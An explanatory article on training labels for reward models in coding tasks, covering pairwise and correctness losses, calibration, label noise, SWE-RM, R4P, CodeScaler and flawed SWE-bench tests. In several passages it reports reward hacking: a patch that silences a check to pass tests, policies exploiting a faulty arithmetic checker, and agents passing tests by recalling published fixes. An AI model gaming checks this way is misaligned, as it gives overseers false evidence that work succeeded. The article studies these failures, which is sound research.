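# Where reward models for expert-level technical tasks get their training signal

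## What does a reward model need from its training labels?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the output of another model. Developers of large language models use reward models because training requires far more judgements than people could give one by one. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they would choose, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model learns what counts as a good output largely from its labels, which are recorded judgements of example outputs. Almost anyone can label which of two poems reads better, but far fewer people can label outputs in software engineering and other technical fields. A bug report from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, illustrates why.

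SymPy has a mode that leaves expressions unevaluated. A user who created a point with the coordinates 1 and 2 in that mode got the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted", although neither coordinate was imaginary. SymPy's developers changed how the code checks for an imaginary part. CodeStory, an AI coding tool, wrote a different patch that skips the check whenever evaluation is off. Both patches remove the reported error and pass the tests for this bug in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software tasks that human reviewers had screened.

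CodeStory's patch is nevertheless wrong, as Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) showed in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*. They could not tell this from comparing the two patches alone and had to read the definitions of two other functions in the library. They found that when evaluation is off, the function that extracts a number's imaginary part returns a value Python treats as true, whatever the number. The developers' patch explicitly checks whether the imaginary part is zero. CodeStory's patch leaves the fault in place and suppresses the check, so SymPy now accepts a point with an imaginary coordinate. Wang and colleagues note that a similar but not identical patch would need another manual review.

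Training a reward model takes thousands of judgments about which patch is better. Who or what can supply them at an affordable cost depends partly on how the model uses them.

### What goes in, what comes out and what it is for

A reward model takes a task and an attempt at it and returns a number. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, built one for software agents, which are language models that read files, run commands and edit code on their own. The input is the agent's whole trajectory, meaning the record of what it read, ran and wrote, followed by the final patch and the question of whether the agent resolved the request. The model answers with one word, YES or NO, and the score is the probability of YES as a share of the two:

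score = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

The reward model never runs the code, so engineers call its feedback execution-free, unlike the execution-based feedback from running tests. It has to read the whole trajectory, which can be long. When its input was limited to 32,000 tokens (word fragments), it could score only 12.5% of trajectories. Raising the limit to 128,000 let it score 99.5%.

The main uses of such a score include reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection. In reinforcement learning, the score is used to train the policy, the model that produces the outputs, by making high-scoring behaviour more likely and low-scoring behaviour less likely. When Shum and colleagues trained an agent using test results alone, its patches passed the tests on 51.8% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Adding the reward model's score to the test results raised this resolve rate to 54.8%. In best-of-n selection,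 an unchanged policy makes n attempts at each task and the reward model picks one. With 32 attempts per task, this raised the resolve rate of the coding model Qwen3-Coder-Flash from 51.6% to 62.0%.

The remaining use is filtering data. *Lecture 2* of Lambert's course on post-training describes the simplest version, rejection sampling, which draws 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt, keeps the ones that score highest, and fine-tunes the model on them as if they were demonstrations. A wrong label can therefore do harm indirectly, by letting a bad example through the filter.

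### Two training objectives

Most reward models of human preference learn from pairs. The method rests on a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, which gives each item a hidden strength and makes the outcome of a comparison depend on the difference. If r_A and r_B are the scores of outputs A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If output A scores 1 point higher than the other output, the model predicts a 73% chance that the judge picks A. If A scores 3 points higher, the predicted chance is 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the pairs. The loss is 0.31 when the chosen output leads by 1 point and 1.31 when it trails by 1, so training adjusts the scores most for pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order.

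The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing, as Lambert points out. A model that has learned only from pairs can therefore rank two patches without any fixed score at which a patch starts to work, and it will rank one above the other even if both are broken.

The alternative is to label each output as correct (y = 1) or incorrect (y = 0) and train the model to output a probability p that it is correct. The loss is −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]. SWE-RM was trained this way on about 100,000 trajectories, which its developers labelled by running each task's tests. Correctness labels can also be used with the pairwise loss, since any correct answer to a problem can be paired as the winner with any incorrect one. Lambert's *Lecture 8* describes this construction for mathematics. Preferences can't be converted into correctness labels, because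 a judge who prefers A to B may still think A is wrong.

With either objective, one number has to represent several qualities. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, points out that a program can meet its functional requirements and still expose a security flaw, or behave correctly and be hard to read. Whoever supplies the labels also determines, usually without saying so, how much each quality counts.

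### Ranking and calibration

AUC ("area under the curve") is one measure of how well a reward model has learned from its labels to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. It is the probability that the model scores a random correct output above a random incorrect one, so random scoring would give about 0.5. Suppose three correct patches score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two incorrect ones score 0.6 and 0.3. Of the six pairs of a correct and an incorrect patch, the model ranks five in the right order and gets only the pair 0.4 and 0.6 wrong, so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

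Calibration measures how closely a score, read as a probability, matches how often outputs with that score are correct. If only 60% of the patches that score 0.9 are correct, the model is overconfident by 0.3 at that score. Expected calibration error groups outputs into bands by score, finds the gap between the average score and the fraction correct in each band, and averages those gaps, weighted by the number of outputs. Calibration and AUC are independent. A model that gives every correct patch 0.3 and every incorrect one 0.2 has a perfect AUC but poor calibration.

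A reward model's AUC and calibration are worth measuring even if it performs well at best-of-n. Shum and colleagues tested two reward models that raised the best-of-n resolve rate by nearly the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points. In reinforcement learning, one led to steady improvement, while the other made training unstable until it collapsed. The model that led to the collapse had an AUC 0.095 lower and a calibration error about three times as large. These differences barely affected the best-of-n results because best-of-n depends only on which attempt scores highest, whereas reinforcement learning uses the score of every attempt, including the many mediocre ones. Since the weaker model was worse on both measures, we can't tell from this comparison which of them did the harm.

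Both models were trained on 20,000 trajectories, so the number of labels doesn't explain the difference between them. The better model's data had two successes for every failure and came from several policies and several collections of tasks, while the worse model's data had one success for every four failures and came from a single outside policy and a single collection. In a separate experiment that varied only the ratio, going from two successes per failure to one per eight failures lowered AUC slightly, from 0.805 to 0.778, but raised calibration error from 0.080 to 0.349. A plausible reason is that a model trained mostly on failures underestimates the chance of success. Calibration also depends on the number of labels. With 500 labelled trajectories, calibration error was 0.481, seven times its value with 100,000.

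### Why the kind of error matters more than the rate

All of this assumed that the labels were right. Suppose that careful, competent judges would prefer patch A to patch B 95% of the time, so that the true preference rate p is 0.95. Now let the annotators slip and record the opposite verdict in a fraction e of cases, whatever the patches contain. This is the standard random-noise model, which *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) adopts with e below one half. A recorded vote for A is then either a verdict for A that survived, which happens with probability p(1 − e), or a verdict for B that flipped, with probability (1 − p)e. Together:

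observed rate = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = p(1 − 2e) + e

With a true rate of p = 0.95 and e = 0.2, the observed rate is 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.77. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the score gap that fits a rate q is ln(q / (1 − q)), so the gap the model learns shrinks from 2.94 to 1.21 but stays positive. Patch A keeps its lead for any e below 0.5, because the observed rate minus 0.5 equals (1 − 2e)(p − 0.5).

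Random noise increases the number of labels needed. A's expected lead in a hundred votes falls from 90 to 54, and for two closely matched patches, reaching the same confidence takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many votes, or 2.8 times as many when e is 0.2. The smaller gap also makes the model underconfident. But the noise doesn't change the order, which matters most. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, prove that ranking all outputs in the same order as the true reward is enough for training to improve on the starting policy. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) likewise treats consistent ordering, rather than exact preference probabilities, as the target.

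Experiments support this arithmetic. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with a quarter of its labels replaced by random ones scored 0.804 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. With half the labels random it scored 0.757, and with all of them random 0.532, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a large reward model as a stand-in for the true judge and trained smaller ones on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. When they added noise to the labels, performance still grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This noise was mild because it followed the Bradley–Terry formula and so fell mostly on near-ties, where a wrong label does little harm.

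With systematic error, the chance of a wrong label depends on what the output contains. Nishimori and colleagues give the example of an annotator who always favours one language model's answers over another's, whatever their quality. In the SymPy case, suppose that hurried reviewers like patches that make an error message disappear, so 70% of them choose CodeStory's. The observed rate for the better patch is then 0.30 and the learned gap is −0.85, which means the reward model scores the worse patch higher. A hundred such labels estimate the 0.30 rate to within about 0.05 and ten thousand to within about 0.005, so more data of the same kind only makes the wrong ranking more certain.

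An average error rate can completely hide errors concentrated in one kind of pair. Suppose a patch silences a check in one pair out of twenty, and labels are wrong on 90% of those pairs but only 2% of the rest. The overall error rate is 6.4%, far below the 20% in the random example, yet the reward model learns to favour patches that silence checks, and a policy trained with it will learn to write them.

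In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on decimal arithmetic, using an automatic checker with deliberate errors. Random errors slowed learning but hardly changed final accuracy. The same was true when the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, because the models learned to avoid that format. False positives, wrong answers that the checker accepted, did more harm when the models could learn to produce them. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at a lower level. When the word was "python", the models learned to write Python code with an invented number as its output, and accuracy collapsed to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. For example, accepting near-misses on one side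 of the right answer could cause a collapse, while accepting them on both sides, which lets through more wrong answers, led only to a plateau.

In these experiments the checker rewarded the policy directly, without a learned reward model. A reward model that learned the same rule from its labels should give the policy the same opportunity, though this is an inference. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards, also concluded that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. According to the review, random errors scale the training signal by 1 minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate, or 1 − 2e when both rates equal e.

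Even so, models can tolerate only so much random noise. One model reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark with the rewards on 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards, but another collapsed when 30% were flipped.

### What makes a task specialised

The SymPy patches have three features that make labels hard to get. The error is hidden, because the flawed patch makes the change requested in the bug report and fails only on an input that nobody had tried. Checking takes a long time because the evidence is in other parts of the library. Few people can do it, since the reviewer has to know what an unevaluated expression is and why Python would treat one as true. An expert here means someone who could do the task or reliably check a solution in the time allowed. A non-expert can state a preference between two solutions but could not reliably check them in that time.

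These features strain the assumption behind preference data that judging is far easier than generating. Lambert makes this claim, and it seems right for poems and explanations. Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) argues in *The Verification Horizon* that the relation is reversing for coding agents, because producing a sophisticated candidate has become easy and verifying it reliably is now the harder problem. The two positions conflict less than they appear to, since anyone can still say which patch they prefer, but the SymPy case shows that this preference may have little to do with which patch works.

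### The candidate sources and three tests for them

Reward models can get labels from four sources. Verified outcomes are labels from a mechanical check, such as a test run or a formal proof. They are only as reliable as the check, and in the SymPy case the check passed the wrong patch. Experts can judge more than whether the tests pass, but they are slow and expensive and do not always agree with one another (Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, counts only agreement beyond what chance would produce). Non-experts are easier to find and can compare what they see, such as how a program behaves or how clearly someone explains it. Users provide labels as they work, when they accept a suggestion, complain about it or later undo the change.

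The Qwen Team proposes judging a training signal by three properties. Scalability is whether developers can produce the signal cheaply in the amounts that training needs. Faithfulness is how much of what the user wanted the signal reflects. Robustness is whether the judgements hold up on varied and hostile inputs, and as the policy gets better at earning reward. In the team's view, most existing signals have two of the three. Unit tests scale and are relatively robust, but they check only a small part of what the user wanted. Language models acting as judges scale and are faithful, but a stronger policy learns to exploit them. Expert review is faithful and robust but does not scale. The team considers users the most faithful source, since the intent is theirs, and a fairly robust one.

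Each criterion relates to a kind of label error. Scalability determines whether random noise is a serious problem, because many cheap, noisy labels can be more useful than a few hundred clean, expensive ones. Unfaithful labels contain systematic error, which collecting more of the same labels will not remove. Robustness concerns the systematic errors that a policy can learn to trigger. An audit of a fixed sample of outputs can miss these errors because the policy may not be triggering them yet.

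The Qwen Team's ratings are rough. In its own experiments, as coding agents grew stronger, some passed the supposedly robust tests by looking up the published fix. Each rating holds for a given policy at a given stage of training, and the team expects no fixed reward to stay effective as policies improve.

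## How do test results become training labels?

Developers who fix a bug often add a test that would have caught it. AI labs collect these fixes and tests from pull requests in public repositories and turn them into tasks that a machine can grade. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code that the maintainers review and then merge. Many pull requests link to an issue, which is a bug report or feature request. *The Verification Horizon* describes SWE-Universe, an automated pipeline that starts from such pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub.

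### From a merged change to a label

The pipeline first splits the merged change into a fix patch, which holds the edits to the program, and a test patch, which holds the edits to its tests. For the SymPy bug, the fix patch changes how the code checks for an imaginary part. A suitable test would create the point (1, 2) in unevaluated mode and expect no error.

The pipeline then restores the repository to its state before the fix and builds an environment where the project can run. The project may need particular versions of Python and dozens of libraries, so the pipeline packs everything into a Docker container, which behaves the same way on any machine. A script inside the container runs the tests and returns pass or fail.

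Before anyone uses the script, the pipeline runs it twice with the test patch in place. The script must fail on the old code and pass once the fix patch is added. A script that passes on the old code can't detect the bug, and one that fails on the developers' own fix would reject a correct answer. If either run goes wrong, an AI agent repairs the script and tries again. This check covers only two versions of the program, one known to be broken and one presumed to work, so it doesn't show how the script will treat the thousands of other patches that agents later write. CodeStory's patch for SymPy passed a test suite of this kind.

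The restored repository's version history may include later commits that contain the fix, so the Qwen Team deletes all history after the date of the pull request. The team also cuts off network access for tasks that don't need it.

An agent gets the issue and the restored code, works on the problem and submits a patch. The script runs on the patched code, and its result becomes the label for the whole trajectory. One environment can grade any number of attempts, so labs usually collect several per task. In *Scalable Supervising Software Agents with Patch Reasoner*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt each of 2,438 tasks six times, producing 14,628 labelled patches. Only about 30% were correct, so they discarded some failures to balance the two classes.

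For SWE-RM, the reward model for software agents described above, Shum and colleagues worked on a larger scale, collecting more than 400,000 trajectories of up to 100 steps each from two Qwen models and Claude Sonnet 4. About 100,000 were usable. They dropped incomplete runs, runs with broken tool calls, and every task that no agent had solved, because such tasks typically have unfair tests or vague descriptions. The last filter removes many bad labels, but it probably also removes some tasks that were simply hard. That would leave the reward model with few training examples of the problems where a better policy would most need its feedback.

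Most merged changes never enter the pipeline. Xu and colleagues looked at Python projects with at least 500 GitHub stars (bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity) and found 364,628 pull requests with a usable description and a small, self-contained fix. Only 102,494, or 28%, included changes to the tests.

### Why train a reward model when the tests exist?

A reward model trained on these labels learns to predict the test result without running anything. This is useful because most of the tasks one would want to score have no tests. The other 72% of pull requests are one example, and any new bug that a user brings to a coding agent is another. Nobody has fixed the bug yet, so no test exists that the developers' fix is known to pass, and an agent that produces ten candidate patches needs some other way to choose among them.

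One alternative is to have a language model write tests for the new bug and keep the patch that passes the most tests. Shum and colleagues compared SWE-RM with two systems that do this. A single attempt by Qwen3-Coder-Flash resolves 51.6% of SWE-bench Verified. With 32 attempts per task, selecting patches with generated tests raised that to only 52.6% and 54.6%, while selecting them with SWE-RM raised it to 62.0%.

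A learned score can also fall anywhere on a scale, whereas a test suite only passes or fails a patch. The suite gives a careful fix the same label as one that barely passes, and a near miss the same label as nonsense. A reward model can also be faster than running tests. Xu and colleagues measured an average of 50 seconds to test the developers' own patch for a task in SWE-bench Verified, while their reward model judged a patch in less than one second. Patches written by language models can take far longer to test because some loop forever. In one evaluation during training, 29 of 49 tasks reached the 30-minute limit.

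A reward model cannot easily become more accurate than its labels. Shum and colleagues acknowledge that their test results are noisy and expect a large, varied dataset to average the noise out. That works for random noise, but not if the tests regularly pass patches that silence a check, as the SymPy tests did.

### What goes into SWE-RM

Earlier reward models for software agents learned from little data. Shum and colleagues list two, one trained on 2,636 examples from 11 repositories and the other on 3,321 examples from 10. SWE-RM's 100,000 trajectories came from about 170 repositories and four public task collections: SWE-Gym, SWE-rebench, SWE-smith and R2E-Gym.

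When reward models were trained on fewer than 5,000 trajectories, the resolve rate from best-of-n selection could fall as the number of candidates grew. Each extra candidate adds another chance that the model will score an unfamiliar trajectory far too high, and one inflated score is enough to decide the selection. Models trained on more than 20,000 trajectories generally improved with more candidates. Beyond 25,000 trajectories, the gains in best-of-n were small, but the gap between the scores of successes and failures kept widening, and calibration kept improving.

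Best-of-n is a poor guide for choosing training data, as tests of different ratios of successes to failures show. On trajectories from the stronger policy, Qwen3-Coder-Max, the reward model trained with one success for every four failures gave the best selection, with a resolve rate of 71.8%. The model trained with two successes per failure reached 71.0%, but its calibration error was 0.121, compared with 0.299 for the first. A developer who looked only at the resolve rate would have picked the worse-calibrated model. Calibration didn't improve steadily as the share of successes rose, though. It was better at one to four than at one to two for both policies, so small differences between these runs may be chance.

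Shum and colleagues also compared reward models trained on trajectories from the Qwen model they would later score, from Claude Sonnet 4, and from a mixture of the two. The mixture gave the highest AUC for both Qwen models (0.804 and 0.751, about 0.02 above the alternatives). For Qwen3-Coder-Flash, it also gave the lowest calibration error, at 0.033, compared with 0.148 for the model's own trajectories and 0.113 for Claude's. For Qwen3-Coder-Max, the model's own trajectories gave slightly better calibration and selection than the mixture.

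Of the task collections used alone, SWE-rebench gave the highest AUC and SWE-smith gave the lowest calibration error. Adding the other collections to SWE-rebench did not raise AUC further. The final recipe draws mainly on SWE-rebench and includes the other collections for calibration and volume.

A reward model can't score a trajectory that exceeds its context length, so a correct solution in that trajectory can't be selected. Long trajectories tend to come from hard tasks, so a short limit especially hurts selection on those tasks. Raising the limit from 16,000 to 256,000 tokens increased the share of trajectories the model could score from 0.5% to 100%, and the share of tasks resolved by selecting among 32 attempts from 66.8% to 74.4%.

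### Why two equal selectors can train so differently

The main finding of the SWE-RM work is the one reported earlier: two reward models with almost the same best-of-n gains led to steady improvement in one training run and collapse in the other. Shum and colleagues explain it through the policy gradient, the rule by which reinforcement learning changes the policy. In its simplest form,

update = average over trajectories τ of r(τ) · ∇ log π(τ)

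where r(τ) is the reward and π(τ) is the probability that the policy produces the trajectory. The term ∇ log π(τ) is the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to make that trajectory more likely. Each trajectory gets a push in proportion to its reward. The ideal update would use true correctness, 1 or 0, in place of r(τ).

A reward model scores the failure above the success in a fraction 1 − AUC of pairs containing one of each, and the update then pushes harder towards the failure. The reward model that led to the collapse misranked roughly one more pair in ten than the other did.

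Their argument about calibration is less convincing. They state that if the scores are perfectly calibrated, the average update equals the ideal one. Suppose, however, that half of all attempts succeed and a reward model gives every attempt 0.5. It is perfectly calibrated, but all the pushes are equal, they cancel on average, and the policy learns nothing. The training method that Shum and colleagues used weakens the link further. It samples 16 attempts at each task and replaces each reward by an advantage:

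advantage = (reward − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

This kind of training uses the differences between the scores of attempts at the same task, so adding 0.2 to every score would spoil the calibration but leave every advantage unchanged.

Neither of the two measures isolates that. The AUC figures pool 16,000 trajectories across 500 tasks, so a reward model can raise its AUC by recognising which tasks are easy. This may be why the earlier SWE-Gym reward model has an AUC of 0.776 on Qwen3-Coder-Flash's trajectories, close to SWE-RM's 0.783, while its selections resolve only 51.2% of tasks, compared with 62.0% for SWE-RM's. More direct evidence comes from the scores on eight randomly chosen tasks with 32 attempts each. The reward model that trained well gave high scores to successes and low scores to failures. The other model's scores for the two groups overlapped, and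 some successes scored lower than failures. That overlap is a plausible cause of the collapse, and a developer could test for it by computing AUC separately for each task.

### Adding the score to the test result

Where tests exist, Shum and colleagues found it best to use both signals. If s is SWE-RM's score, between 0 and 1, the reward for an attempt is

- 1 + s if the patch passes the tests,
- 0 + s if the agent finishes but the patch fails,
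- −0.5 + s if the agent never finishes.

A passing patch earns between 1 and 2 and a failing one between 0 and 1, so the learned score can't rank a failure above a success. It only ranks attempts that have the same test result. The only exception is that an unfinished attempt can earn more than a finished failure. For example, an unfinished attempt with a learned score of 0.9 earns 0.4, which is more than a finished failure with a score of 0.2 earns.

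The reward model's score has the most influence on tasks where all 16 attempts fail. If the reward came from tests alone, every attempt would get the same reward, every advantage would be zero, and the policy would learn nothing from the task. Under the combined reward, all the differences between attempts come from the reward model. Dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges small differences, so scores of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.05 have the same effect as scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5. The reward model needs to rank failed attempts well because nothing checks it on these tasks.

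On SWE-bench Verified, training with a reward that combined tests and the score reached 54.8%, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. With tests alone, performance improved slowly and levelled off early. With the score alone, it improved faster at first but levelled off below the combined reward's result, probably because nothing corrected the score's mistakes. The three-point gap between the combined reward and tests alone amounts to 15 of the 500 tasks, each attempted once, and could be due to chance. But the combined reward also came first on all four other benchmarks that Shum and colleagues tried, which include other programming languages and, in Terminal Bench, command-line work.

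| Benchmark (% of tasks solved) | Tests and score | Score alone | Tests alone | Badly calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Live (Lite) | 22.4 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 12.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 35.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 | 21.0 |
| Multi-SWE-bench Mini | 20.0 | 18.8 | 18.5 | 10.0 |
| Terminal Bench | 32.5 | 31.3 | 30.0 | 15.0 |

The score alone did about as well as the tests alone, which is encouraging for tasks that have no tests. But the result depends heavily on the quality of the reward model. The scorer in the last column was comparable at best-of-n, yet the policy trained on it solved roughly half as many tasks. That scorer was trained on 5,000 trajectories, all from another policy and one collection, with two failures for every success. Shum and colleagues call it poorly calibrated, but it also had a lower AUC.

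### Comparing patches with one another

SWE-RM takes the agent's whole trajectory as input. Xu and colleagues object that a reward model trained this way becomes tied to one agent's style of working and may do badly on another's. SWE-RM did transfer to a third policy, OpenHands-LM-32B, where its selections resolved 48.8% of tasks, compared with 44.6% for the best earlier method. But all of its test trajectories came from the same agent software, OpenHands, so this result doesn't refute the objection.

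Xu and colleagues' own reward model, R4P, receives only the issue and four candidate patches. It reasons in text and then lists the patches it judges correct. They trained it by reinforcement learning on the test-labelled patches described above, with a reward equal to the share of the four patches it classified correctly. Comparing patches gives the model some of the context that a single patch lacks. For example, if one patch reads a dictionary entry directly and another handles the case where the entry is missing, the difference suggests a possible bug. When models judged patches one at a time, they accepted too many wrong ones.

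R4P correctly judged 72.2% of 1,340 patches, about half of which were correct. The model it was trained from scored 61.9% when judging patches in groups and 55.9% when judging them one at a time. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar accuracy to R4P, at 71.5% and 72.7%, but R4P got all four verdicts right in 41.8% of groups, compared with 36.4% for o3 and 34.6% for Gemini.

R4P's 72% accuracy was high enough to train an agent. Xu and colleagues used R4P as the only source of reward for a simple agent built on Qwen3-32B, which trained on 4,578 issues without running any tests. The agent's resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified rose by 10 points to 26.2%, and to 32.8% when R4P also chose among 16 attempts. This fits the earlier finding that a policy can learn from very noisy rewards as long as the errors don't favour something it can easily produce.

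It is less clear whether R4P's errors are the harmless kind. Xu and colleagues report that when they ran it 32 times on each patch, 88.8% of patches got the same verdict every time. This stability rules out one form of random noise, but systematic errors would also repeat. R4P was less accurate on patches that change only a few lines, and Xu and colleagues advise against rewarding extremely short ones. They also warn that a fixed reward model's scores may drift from true quality as the policy improves. And since R4P doesn't use the rest of the repository as input, it would probably have had difficulty judging the two SymPy patches, where the decisive evidence was in functions that neither patch changed.

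### CodeScaler and the value of good tests

This last difficulty mostly disappears in programming contests, because a solution is a single self-contained program. In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model for such problems with the pairwise loss. They first trained a policy on 24,000 contest problems with carefully verified tests and kept the programs it wrote during training, which ranged from poor to good. Each pair combined a preferred program that passed every test with a rejected program that failed at least one. They also used programs written for a different problem as rejected examples, so that the reward model would learn to give low scores to code that doesn't address the question.

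A pairwise reward model has no fixed zero, which causes a problem with invalid code. A program with a syntax error fails as soon as it is run, but a reward model may give it a high score because it looks plausible. Zhu and colleagues therefore parse each program first. They give invalid code a reward of 0 and convert the raw score z of valid code to ln(1 + e^z), which is always positive, so valid code always gets a higher reward than invalid code.

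Policies trained with CodeScaler as the reward outperformed policies trained with the tests. Averaged over four benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 38.56% with CodeScaler and 37.01% with tests, and a 14-billion-parameter model scored 43.35% and 39.12%. This is surprising because CodeScaler imitates test results. Zhu and colleagues credit its graded score, which can distinguish between programs with the same test results. Two existing reward models did worse than the tests in the same experiment, so a graded score alone is not enough.

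Policies did worse on all three benchmarks reported when they were trained with a second reward model, whose labels came from tests written by a language model instead of the verified tests. On problems from the contest site Codeforces, the score fell from 15.95% to 11.58%. Loosening the labels to count a program as correct if it passed more than 70% of the tests lowered the average score slightly, from 38.56% to 37.94%, but improved results on two of the four benchmarks.

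CodeScaler ranks a random correct program above a random incorrect one 87.9% of the time, compared with 75% to 78% for SWE-RM on repository tasks. The comparison is loose because Zhu and colleagues tested CodeScaler on programs from the same policy and the same problems that supplied its training data. When choosing among eight candidate programs, it performed about as well as a method that writes and runs tests, and took 0.31 seconds per problem instead of 3.20.

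To train on problems that have no tests, Zhu and colleagues had a language model write 20,000 new problems, added them to the original 24,000 and used CodeScaler as the only reward. The 8-billion-parameter model rose from 24.96% to 39.60%, but it had already reached 38.56% when trained on the original 24,000, so the new problems added only about one percentage point. The experiment shows that training with CodeScaler remains stable without tests, unlike training with one of the rival reward models. It is only weak evidence that a learned score makes untested problems valuable.

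### Formal proof as a label

A test checks a program only on particular inputs, while a formal proof can cover every input that its theorem describes. To use proofs as labels, someone first writes the required property as a theorem in a language such as Lean or Rocq. A model writes the program and a proof that the program has the property. A proof checker goes through the proof step by step and rejects it if any step doesn't follow. Persuasive writing and lucky guesses can't get an invalid proof accepted, so a checked proof is the strictest verified outcome available.

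An accepted proof establishes that the program has the property, but a rejected proof shows only that the model's proof is wrong, and the program may still be correct. A reward model trained to predict proof results would therefore partly learn which programs are easy to prove things about.

Until recently, proofs about real software took experts years, so few people considered them as a source of labels at scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The work started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library large numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. The proofs cover all inputs up to a limit, rather than a random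 sample.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes and a mathematical model of a Linux system on a RISC-V processor. Within those limits, the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. The proofs don't show that the program computes the right answer, so an image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file could satisfy the same theorem.

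The assumptions about the machine can be wrong too. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified implementation of zlib, a widely used compression library. The fuzzing found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the software that the verified program runs on. The proof assumes that the runtime works correctly.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes the specification: choosing the property, the model of the system and the assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, but the point holds regardless, and it applies even more strongly in training. A policy that writes its own theorems could earn its reward by proving trivial ones, so someone or something else has to supply the theorem. *lf-lean* describes one way to automate this when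 translating programs from Rocq to Lean. A tool uses the original source code to generate a theorem that any valid translation must satisfy, then grades the model's translation and proof against it. This works because the original program, including any bugs, defines what counts as correct.

A bug fix has no such reference, because the existing program is wrong. For the SymPy issue, the natural theorem to take from the user's bug report is that a point with real coordinates never triggers the error in unevaluated mode. Both the developers' patch and CodeStory's satisfy it. To distinguish them, the theorem would also have to require that imaginary coordinates still trigger the error, a requirement that isn't in the report.

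## When does a test give the wrong label?

CodeStory's wrong patch passes because SymPy's tests for the bug never use an imaginary coordinate in unevaluated mode. This is a false positive. Tests also produce false negatives, rejecting patches that work. A suite that checks behaviour correctly can still miss other things engineers care about, such as how easy the code is to maintain.

### Tests that reject correct work

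Developers write tests to check their own fix, so the tests may depend on details that other fixes wouldn't share. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from pylint, a tool that analyses Python code. A user asked for pylint's diagram generator to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and their test file imports that function by name, although the name wasn't in the user's request. If a patch solves the problem but has no function with that name, the test file crashes with an import error before any checks run.

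The other example is also from SymPy, whose function `nthroot_mod` finds the numbers x for which xⁿ leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. A user reported that it misses the root 0 when a is a multiple of p. SymPy's developers fixed this and two other issues in one pull request, and the tests cover all three. The benchmark gives the agent only one of the three reports, so it can fix what that report describes and still fail.

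OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problems they flagged. The reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the audited tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details, as in the pylint case. In 18.8%, they checked for behaviour that the description left out, as in the `nthroot_mod` case. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

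The 59.4% applies only to these tasks, which OpenAI chose because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. Selecting tasks this way is bound to pick out a larger share of those with unfair tests. About 82 of the selected tasks are flawed, which is 16% of the benchmark's 500. That is a minimum, since it assumes that the other 362 tasks are all sound.

The 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably probably have fairer tests, but a model can also pass an unfair test if it has memorized the published fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from the web framework Django, require an `edit_only` parameter that the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. A reward model trained on labels from such tests could learn to favour patches that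 resemble the developers' own.

These flaws remained in SWE-bench Verified even though OpenAI had three experts examine each of 1,699 tasks and kept the best 500. An automated pipeline like the one in the previous section would not detect either flaw, because both sets of tests fail on the old code and pass on the developers' fix.

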